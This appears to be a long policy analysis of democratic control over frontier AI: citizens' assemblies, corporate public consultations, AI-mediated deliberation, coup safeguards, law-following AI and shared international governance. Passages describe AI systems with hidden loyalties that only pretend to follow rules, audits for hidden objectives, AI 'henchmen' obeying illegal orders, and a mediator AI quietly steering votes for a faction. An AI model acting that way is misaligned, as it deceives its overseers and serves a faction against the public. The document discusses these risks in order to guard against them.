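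A body of 100 is also small. Even if members are drawn perfectly at random, a view held by 60 percent of humanity will fail to get a majority of seats about 3 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, the risk is negligible.

### A witness to an AI slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that developers should improve AI models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access to its systems that employees have. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, replied, "Dario is right."

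The agreement had limits. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies in democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

Eleven days later, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, proposed a way to make a slowdown last. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race to a *stag hunt*, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe,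 and the hare for the lead one company or country can get by racing.

Some invented payoffs show how this works:

| | Everyone else holds back | Somebody else races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 | 6 |

Holding back is the better choice if there is more than a 60 percent chance that everyone else will too. Even if ten rivals are each 95 percent likely to keep their word, the chance that all ten will is just under 60 percent, so a developer who would much prefer the slowdown should still race. A small increase in trust can then change every developer's decision.

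Landemore and Tang conclude that participants in the AI race need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe, not a world government. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

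The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, a developer would race even if certain that everyone else would hold back, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a safe slowdown. That is probably true for most people. But a leader who hopes to turn a lead into lasting control of the world might well value racing alone at 12, and no witness could persuade that leader to stop by giving assurance that the others would hold back.

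Independent funding would also be hard to find, because AI companies and governments have most of the money and the United Nations gets its budget from governments. Landemore proposed in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that governments fund national assemblies and the UN convene a final global one. A funder has less leverage if it pays the whole budget before the members meet, but it can still refuse to fund the next assembly.

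The members also can't tell for themselves how fast a model is improving, so they would have to rely on evaluators, whose access comes from the companies. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at setting norms but poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, partly because the necessary details may be dangerous to share. That suggests a division of work in which the assembly decides what level of risk is acceptable and evaluators paid from an independent fund measure it. The companies would then no longer set the thresholds they are judged by.

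Nobody would have to obey the assembly. Landemore compares the document her August plan would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but has gained influence over decades. She adds that those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. These penalties could work against a small country or a struggling company, but they would be much less effective against the United States, which controls much of the supply of advanced chips and would have to impose the penalty on itself.

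Members could also face pressure at home. China would have about 17 of every 100 seats, and its government could punish a Chinese member who voted to condemn a Chinese laboratory. A secret ballot would hide how each member voted, but not what they said in discussion.

Landemore and Tang have held similar views for some time. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for involving randomly chosen citizens. Landemore has since proposed a new plan because she thinks little time remains. It would start with a quick consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, followed by online discussions and then by citizens' assemblies that could amend or replace the earlier results. She acknowledges that the models' values could distort the first draft. If the later stages never took place, the public would be left with that draft.

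### Frazier's council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a more modest proposal that one government could carry out alone. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving for two years, would choose three model constitutions. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Developers could refuse, but few would want to lose the government's business, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the same standard.

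The Council would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would check each submission for gaps and risks. Council members couldn't write a constitution at this stage, though later Councils could amend those in force.

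Before starting, the members would take a three-month course on AI. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and CAISI would probably play a central part in compiling and checking them. The companies that submit constitutions would therefore help teach the members how to judge those constitutions. The experts could influence the members without lying, for example by spending two weeks on why strict rules make models less useful and an afternoon on what happens when a president orders a model to break the law. Members could protect themselves if they had their own budget and could call their own witnesses, much as the Cambridge review board questioned both sides about DNA research in 1976.

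Offering three constitutions also gives developers more freedom than it gives the public. If two of them forbid a model from helping a head of state ignore a court and the third does not, a developer can adopt the third. The most permissive constitution therefore sets the effective limit, so the Council would have to ensure that none of the three is permissive.

In one respect, though, the proposal would restrain the government as well as the companies. A president who wanted AI systems that put loyalty to the White House first could not buy them under ordinary federal contracts unless the Council had approved a constitution that allowed it. This protection would be valuable if Congress wrote it into law with no exemption for the military, but a president could cancel it if it were only a procurement policy.

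All 100 members would be American, while people across the world use the models. Frazier's council is therefore a way to give one country's public some control over its government's purchases, but it would be a poor choice for settling questions on behalf of humanity.

### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Governments already have a global forum on AI, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Every government had an equal seat. This is an improvement for countries that have had no say in how others build AI, but it does not give their people a seat. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in written submissions before the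 meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, adds that the Dialogue reaches organisations with the resources to take part in international meetings. It doesn't naturally reach, for example, the *quilombola* communities of Rio de Janeiro (descendants of people who escaped slavery), which associate AI with surveillance.

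A coalition of charities and universities wants to fill this gap with a Citizens' Track. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), appeared on the day the Dialogue opened. The design combines public deliberation organised through global institutions with community assemblies organised by local people. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes a "docking point" that would connect the two.

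Local assemblies are hard for a single faction to capture because there could be thousands of them with different hosts. The docking point is an easier target because somebody there would have to condense thousands of discussions into a few pages for diplomats. A faction that controlled this summary wouldn't need to control the assemblies. Publishing every assembly's conclusions in full would at least let other people check the summary.

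Money is a more immediate problem. In May, the coalition was still raising funds and working out its governance, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026). By September, it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies. Governments at the Dialogue have no duty to act on the results, and the Dialogue itself produced a co-chairs' summary rather than binding rules. The Citizens' Track has too little power for now to be worth capturing.

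### Lafont's objection

Even if somebody solved these problems and created an honest, well-funded global assembly whose decisions were binding, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would still object. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving such bodies the power to decide requires *blind deference* from everyone else. Citizens would have to obey decisions without having followed the reasons for them and without any control over the people who made them.

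The usual answer is that the members resemble the public, so their verdict is what the public would think if it had the same time and information. Lafont replies that the members resemble the public only before they deliberate. The assembly is meant to let them change their minds, and once they have, they no longer think like the people they represent. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can't tell whether deliberating would have changed their mind or left them in the minority.

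Capture makes this worse. Suppose an assembly starts with 600 members who want to wait a century and 400 who don't, and six months later it votes 550 to 450 to launch. An outside observer couldn't tell whether the members had learned something important about space settlement or an AI adviser controlled by the consortium had focused on swaying the 150 most persuadable people.

Defenders of assemblies point out that people routinely defer to others. Few voters, for example, read the bills their representatives pass. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggested in 2012 that an assembly could be a trusted guide for people who have no time to study a question, because its members have no career or party to protect. Lafont can answer that voters are able to remove a legislator but cannot hold a randomly chosen member accountable after the verdict. Trust in an assembly also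 has to rest on evidence that it was independent.

Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies should not stand alone. The public could watch them work, send in arguments, force a question onto the agenda by petition, and challenge a result in a referendum. Her 2026 plan also pairs assemblies with referendums where possible. Ireland did much the same when it put its assembly's advice on abortion to a national vote, so voters did not have to defer to the 99 citizens in the assembly.

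Oregon gives the public even more control. Since 2010, panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters have studied some of the state's ballot measures and written a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' guide. Everyone then votes as usual. Lafont herself accepts assemblies that inform public debate or challenge a prevailing opinion, but objects to those that replace the public's judgment.

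A worldwide referendum on who owns the stars would answer much of her objection, but a faction could then try to persuade billions of voters who are less informed than the assembly's members. It seems better to hold both an assembly and a referendum, so that a faction would have to win over both groups. Organisers could also run several assemblies at once, with separate funders, witnesses and AI advisers. If five assemblies each began with 60 percent in favour of waiting and only one moved far from that figure, the public would have good reason to ask why.

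## Public consultations run by AI companies

Several AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. The company that runs such a consultation also owns the product under discussion. It chooses the participants and the question, interprets the replies and decides whether to act on them. It also controls the default outcome, because its existing rules stay in force if it does nothing.

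### From three sentences to a change in Claude

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that develops ways for the public to steer technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The two organizations used *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which a grader model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt better fits a written principle. Training then rewards responses like the one picked. At the time, Claude's constitution was a list of 58 principles chosen by Anthropic's employees.

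Participants voted on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's short statements and can add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast an average of 34 votes each. In three of the statements, participants asked for AI that was accessible to people with disabilities or understanding of them. These statements eventually changed a commercial model, but only after the organisers had made a long series of choices.

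They first had to decide who counted as the public. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on the same project, explains that the company considered recruiting through social media advertising or its own networks, but chose a sample of US adults that was representative by age, gender, income and geography. It admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had produced many nonsensical responses. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about generative AI and discussed it.

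The organisers also chose the question. They invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the result much, because participants soon had many other statements to vote on. They are probably right about the wording, but every example concerned how a chatbot should behave, and the organisers did not ask whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or who should control them.

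The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and 275 remained. Most of the criteria were routine, such as removing duplicates and hateful remarks. The moderators also removed requests that they considered technically infeasible or that concerned the product's capabilities instead of its values. One was for AI to report illegal activity, which a chatbot can't start doing just because its constitution changes. Another was to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Both removals are defensible, but they show that the organisers decided what the public could ask for.

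To turn votes into rules, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. A statement with 90 percent agreement in one group and 80 percent in the other would have scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers had set that cutoff to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, so the length of the company's document determined how much agreement a public idea needed.

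The three disability statements passed. The researchers merged them into one principle, under which the grader should prefer the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The finished constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Early versions of both were so cautious that they might answer "hey" with an apology, so the company gave harmlessness less weight in training. The final models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, although Anthropic calls the difference small. It also refused to tell a very scary story about death, probably because one of its principles favoured the "least scary"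 response. No test directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic's last choice was whether to use any of this in a product. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the company's March 2024 models, reports that Anthropic added one principle from the public process, about disability, to Claude's constitution. Three sentences from the public had changed a widely used product, which is an achievement. But Anthropic had picked an uncontroversial principle from a list of 75 and was free to pick none.

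### What a consensus filter leaves out

Multiplying the two groups' support protects a minority, because a statement that one group dislikes can't pass on the other group's votes alone. It also excludes statements on the most divisive questions. Two of the example statements were that AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty and that it should do the reverse. Neither had enough support across both groups, so the public constitution doesn't settle the question, and Anthropic remained free to decide it.

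The same method would work badly for deciding who owns the stars. Suppose 60 percent of humanity wants to wait a century and 40 percent backs the consortium. If 95 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second agree with waiting, waiting scores 0.095. If 5 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second agree with launching now, launching scores 0.045. Both proposals would fail, while a statement that settlers should treat one another fairly would pass easily. The resulting document would be popular but contain no rule about launches, so the consortium would launch its ships.

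Anthropic's later work has gathered more opinions without giving the public more control. According to Landemore, the company used an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It says it sought feedback on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but does not mention a public consultation. Landemore wants the company to open the next revision to Claude users.

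### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by paying ten outside teams $100,000 each to design consultations, choosing them from nearly 1,000 applicants (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Their projects included video discussion tools and ways for crowds to audit models. VentureBeat reported that the teams found people's opinions could change from one day to the next and that polarised groups were hard to bring to agreement.

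In January 2024, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. It had two members, according to The Star's *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024). Landemore, who advised the grant programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's main public result so far, a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI showed them prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible responses, and asked them to rank the responses and explain why. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. An AI system then ranked the same responses by applying it.

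The participants agreed with the AI system about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of responses at a time, random rankings would have scored 50 percent, so the result is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. The AI system had also been trained earlier on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

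A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered dangers that a person ranking a single conversation would probably miss, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale. Their decisions may have been sound, and a representative assembly with the same information might have agreed. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users and business customers can't override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

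OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It did publish the data, so outsiders can check whether it ignored any preferences.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta runs its consultations with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and they involve more discussion than the exercises at Anthropic or OpenAI. Participants read prepared materials, talk in online groups of eight to ten, and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after, so the organisers can see how their views change.

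The largest forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in Meta's virtual worlds. It led to mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for people who create public worlds. This is the only product change that Meta names on its page about the forums. Meta then held forums on generative AI, with 1,545 participants in 2023 and 887 in 2024.

In November 2025, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Meta for a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that the 503 participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk work but wary of using them for complex medical or financial tasks. They became more willing to let agents act alone if a person had to give final approval.

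These are sensible views, and a company that ignored them would probably lose customers. It is harder to tell how a forum could produce a result the companies didn't want. The question at the 2024 forum was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" to users, which assumes they should. Participants could argue for limits, but the question gave them no obvious way to reject the product.

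The main exercises on AI compare as follows:

| Exercise | Convener | Who took part | What they considered | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | No, but Claude 3 gained one principle |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams with grants | Ways for the public to set rules for AI | No, but OpenAI formed a small team |
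| Generative AI forum, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for how generative AI engages with users | No |
| Generative AI forum, 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How agents should interact with users | No |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which responses to sensitive prompts were best | No, but OpenAI adopted some changes |
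| AI interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Their uses of AI and hopes for it | No |
| AI agents forum, 2025 | Meta and five other companies, with Stanford | 503 people in India and the US | How people should use agents | No |

### When an AI runs the discussion

Thousands of people can't all hear one another as a small group can, but an AI mediator could read everything they write and look for common ground. The best-known test is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rules are legitimate only if everyone affected could accept them in free discussion.

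Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Groups preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Members' views tended to move closer together afterwards. The successful statements took account of the minority's objections instead of simply repeating the majority's opinion. An online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

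A 56 percent preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The more important result is that the machine did at least as well as they did, because software can serve thousands of groups at once. But the machine doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a false statement.

DeepMind used the part of the machine that predicts rankings to find the draft that members would like best. A faction could use the same predictions to find the draft it likes best among those that most members would still accept. In the earlier vote on sharing a star system's resources, the consortium needed to know what the middle member would accept, and a mediator that had read every member's opinion could provide that information. Each member would see a polite, well-written compromise and have no way of knowing that the machine could have offered a better one.

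Mediators can also distort a discussion without anyone intending it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualistic than any society, and they tended to reduce the variety of human moral views. If such a model summarised humanity's opinions, it might leave some out.

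Landemore suggests having several models debate one another. This would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, though a few companies would still control all the models. A convener could also publish the drafts the mediator rejected and let outsiders run the same opinions through a different system.

These safeguards may soon matter for much larger consultations. According to Landemore, Bakker proposed in March 2026 that the leading models could together draft a constitution for AI that most of the world would accept. Meta's forums already use an AI moderator, but it mainly manages the conversation, which gives it less power than a mediator that writes the conclusions.

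### Participation washing

The main criticism of these exercises is that consulting people without giving them power makes a company's decisions look legitimate but doesn't change them. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned of this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the term for participation without real decision-making power or follow-through.

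In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who studied city planning in the United States, described a "ladder" of citizen participation. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to win support for what they have already decided. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, they inform and consult people but needn't act on what they hear. Citizens share or hold power only on the top rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations about AI on the middle rungs, and every exercise in the table belongs there too.

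*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) reports a related objection from the philosophers Schuster and Kilov, who argue that the current proposals for aligning AI democratically all use undemocratic procedures. The paper replies that a method such as Constitutional AI is compatible with rule by experts or by the public, because either could write the principles. That is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify a process in which the company picks which of the public's principles to use.

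*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also criticizes research on public input for focusing mostly on the period before a model's release. It argues that people need a way to raise problems together once they have seen how a model behaves, just as citizens of a democracy can object to what their government is doing and withdraw their consent. None of the exercises in the table gave participants a right to return and demand a correction.

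The companies don't claim that their consultations amount to democratic control. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reports that OpenAI's call for grant applications described them as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs could distract from the need for public input into how companies govern themselves. Rose, then at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using democratic input was "very real".

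By June 2026, after leaving Meta, Rose was more critical of the industry's early efforts. Rose said that many people had seen them as "nice to have" and that organisations had found it easy to keep them separate from their main decisions. This judgment is persuasive because Rose helped to build one of the largest programmes and still supports public consultation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, similarly finds that companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

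### Is some input better than none?

A company has to give its model some values, and without consultation its staff alone will choose them. Public input can at least reveal what the staff have missed, as the disability principle did. Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. An imperfect consultation could likewise be a start.

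But women won the vote by pressuring governments that depended on them. If AI ends that dependence, a small consultation might never grow into anything more. It could even delay change if lawmakers believe the public already has a say.

Consulting more people wouldn't always protect them from concentrated power. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 percent of participants in the project's global surveys agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. It also reports that 28 percent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that the outcome would be better. A faction that controlled the AI could cite such answers as a mandate.

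Partial input seems worth having if nobody mistakes it for consent. A company could make it more valuable by committing in advance either to adopt any principle that passed an agreed threshold or to publish its reasons for refusing. Emmanuel Macron made a stronger promise to France's climate convention and largely broke it, but the public could see that he had because the members had published their proposals.

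*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the disagreements that a consensus filter removes. The public would regularly revise the constitution of a national AI model, such as one for Denmark, and a deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include both the majority's and the minority's versions, with a record of who proposed each and why. If the same group kept losing revision after revision, anyone could see the pattern and ask whether somebody had captured the process.

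Beltoft and colleagues tested the design in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens had bad intentions, as long as people acting in good faith held 75 percent of the seats in the deliberative body. This is encouraging about the risk from hostile members of the public, but the simulation assumes that no faction has chosen the deliberative body's members. A faction that could choose them wouldn't need to influence the other citizens.

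## Spreading control of AI and of resources

An AI company that ignores a public consultation loses little, and a consortium whose machines build, guard and fly its ships could ignore even a binding global assembly. The assembly's decisions would constrain the consortium only if somebody outside it had the power to enforce them.

Researchers have proposed spreading that power by dividing control of AI systems or by dividing resources. Nearly all of these proposals need the consent of the companies and governments they would restrain. That consent is probably easiest to get now, while those companies and governments still depend on workers, soldiers, allies and suppliers.

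### Guarding against coups

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that would put more people in a position to stop one.

Some proposals set rules for legitimate use. Developers would write into their model constitutions that AI must refuse to help with a coup, and put similar limits in their contracts with governments. Armies would organise their machines so that no single person could command enough of them to seize power. For example, many officers could each control a few robots, or any order to a large group could require the approval of several officials and be open to veto by a court. More speculatively, a country could bar its autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens. A ruler facing an uprising would then need human soldiers, who could refuse, as Louis XVI feared his would in 1789.

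A head of state and a legislature would have to accept such limits on the army. Laws are harder to pass and repeal than a company's internal policy, which can be adopted or dropped in a week, but a popular leader could still rewrite them in an emergency. Harmful requests can also be hard to spot. Someone in the early stages of planning a power grab may ask the same questions as someone planning a lawful lobbying campaign, so Davidson and his colleagues want companies to keep logs and review patterns across many conversations. Such reviews would be little help with a robot army, because a single obeyed order might be enough to seize power.

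Rules are also useless if an AI only pretends to follow them, so the three researchers recommend audits for hidden loyalties. They cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams that could examine its training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors would therefore need much deeper access than ordinary customers have. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators in September 2026 could be a start if it includes the training data and code.

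A company can also make hidden loyalties harder to insert. It could have different teams write the model's rules, produce the training data and run the training, so that nobody controls every step. It could then store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. These precautions have to bind the chief executive too, who would have to approve them. They could also fail if the auditors relied on AI from the company they were auditing, since that AI might have the same hidden loyalty.

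Transparency would let more people help oversee AI. Companies would report what their systems can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. The reports would go to employees, auditors, officials and legislators from every major party, and to the public where that is safe. Companies could also set their AI to alert independent outsiders if somebody asks it for help with a coup. But a government could classify the information before it reaches legislators, and a legislator who learns that an executive is plotting still needs some way to intervene.

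Sharing access to AI would give outsiders more than a warning. The report treats different capabilities differently:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with oversight by several government bodies |
| Hacking and cyber defence | At first only people securing critical systems, later more users |
| AI research | The developer's employees and independent auditors |
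| Strategy and planning | The public where possible, otherwise at least board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

The last row matters most to a deliberating body. If the consortium has an adviser that can predict how every member will vote, the members need one that can spot what it is doing.

The report also recommends dividing authority over what developers build and release. A contract could give the company and the government each a veto over a dangerous project. Strong boards could restrain executives, and employees could keep a say even after AI can replace them. The failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 is a reason not to rely too heavily on boards.

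Davidson and his colleagues argue that a leader who doesn't know who will come out on top has good reason to support measures that restrain everyone. MacAskill makes the related point in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. This reasoning should persuade most people, but not a leader who is sure of winning or who values domination for its own sake. The measures might still stop that leader if others adopted them first. They might also keep less determined people from ever seeing an opportunity.

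### AI that obeys the law

A broader safeguard would be AI that refuses all illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They would have to obey at least the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls an agent without such limits an "AI henchman".

One of its examples is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who insulted a guard. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the staff acted in good faith and the state may be immune. The AI also wouldn't fear prison. O'Keefe and his co-authors conclude that the law should keep AI out of sensitive government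 jobs unless its developers can show that it reliably obeys the law.

This could help a deliberating body a great deal. If a treaty and national laws made the assembly's verdict binding, the AI systems that fuel and fly the consortium's ships would refuse to launch them in violation of it, so the assembly would not need an army to enforce it. The consortium would have to retrain or replace its AI, which would take time and might attract attention.

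Legislatures would have to impose the requirement and find ways to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI could refuse to do business with agents that lack a certificate, or that manufacturers could design chips that won't run uncertified agents. A government might resist the requirement if it feared that a rival with fewer scruples would automate faster.

Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, whoever can change or interpret the law would still have a great deal of power. An AI could try to predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance that somebody might bribe the judge or obtain a pardon. But many legal limits on a government never come before a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If government AI must accept those interpretations, a president could order it to treat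 a power grab as lawful, but if it may reject them, its designers gain some of the president's authority. The paper does not resolve this problem.

Judges could also become too powerful, because one district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of millions of AI agents overnight. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country, so that litigants couldn't pick a friendly judge.

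Neither remedy helps much if a faction controls the lawmakers. China's legislature redesigned Hong Kong's elections by passing a decision, and an AI built to obey Hong Kong's law would have helped keep opposition candidates off the ballot. A global decision also raises the problem of whose law applies. The consortium could move its ships to a country that had never recognised the assembly.

More than forty scholars discussed such difficulties at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a concern that AI would enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended. Developers would also have to choose whether AI should read laws literally or according to their purpose, a choice judges usually make. Some participants worried that giving legal duties to AI would draw attention away from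 its makers. But few disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter government AI less than they deter human officials. The case for law-following AI is therefore strongest in government, where a coup would also be most dangerous.

### The Intelsat model

One country's laws can't do much to stop that country from dominating the others. Several governments could instead develop the most powerful AI together and divide the votes among themselves. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests modelling such a project on the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

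The United States could have built the network alone but chose a joint project, largely to win friends in the Cold War. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members' votes depended on their estimated use of the system, based on international telephone traffic. Long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico also counted, which inflated the American share.

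The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could delay those decisions but couldn't block them if the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

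Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the United States' vote at 40 percent, however much it used the system. Intelsat is a rare case of a dominant country setting up a valuable project and then giving up its majority.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would have 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves would receive 10 percent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent.

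The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 percent, just enough to decide everything without other countries. But companies would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent of the shares available to them, and votes followed the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It would then need only the consent of five other founders to make major decisions.

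That consent is valuable because would-be dictators are rare among democratic leaders. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 5 percent chance of being one, the chance that at least five of them were would be about 1 in 30,000. This protection applies only to decisions that need several leaders' agreement, so it matters a great deal which decisions count as major.

Votes alone wouldn't stop the United States from taking over the project once it had succeeded. The plan would therefore put half the computing power in other founding countries and give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down the data centres. It would also encrypt the model and split it among the founders, with two-thirds of them needed to unlock it. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, which might give the government hosting a data centre a chance to copy it. A leader might also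 use the switches to threaten the others.

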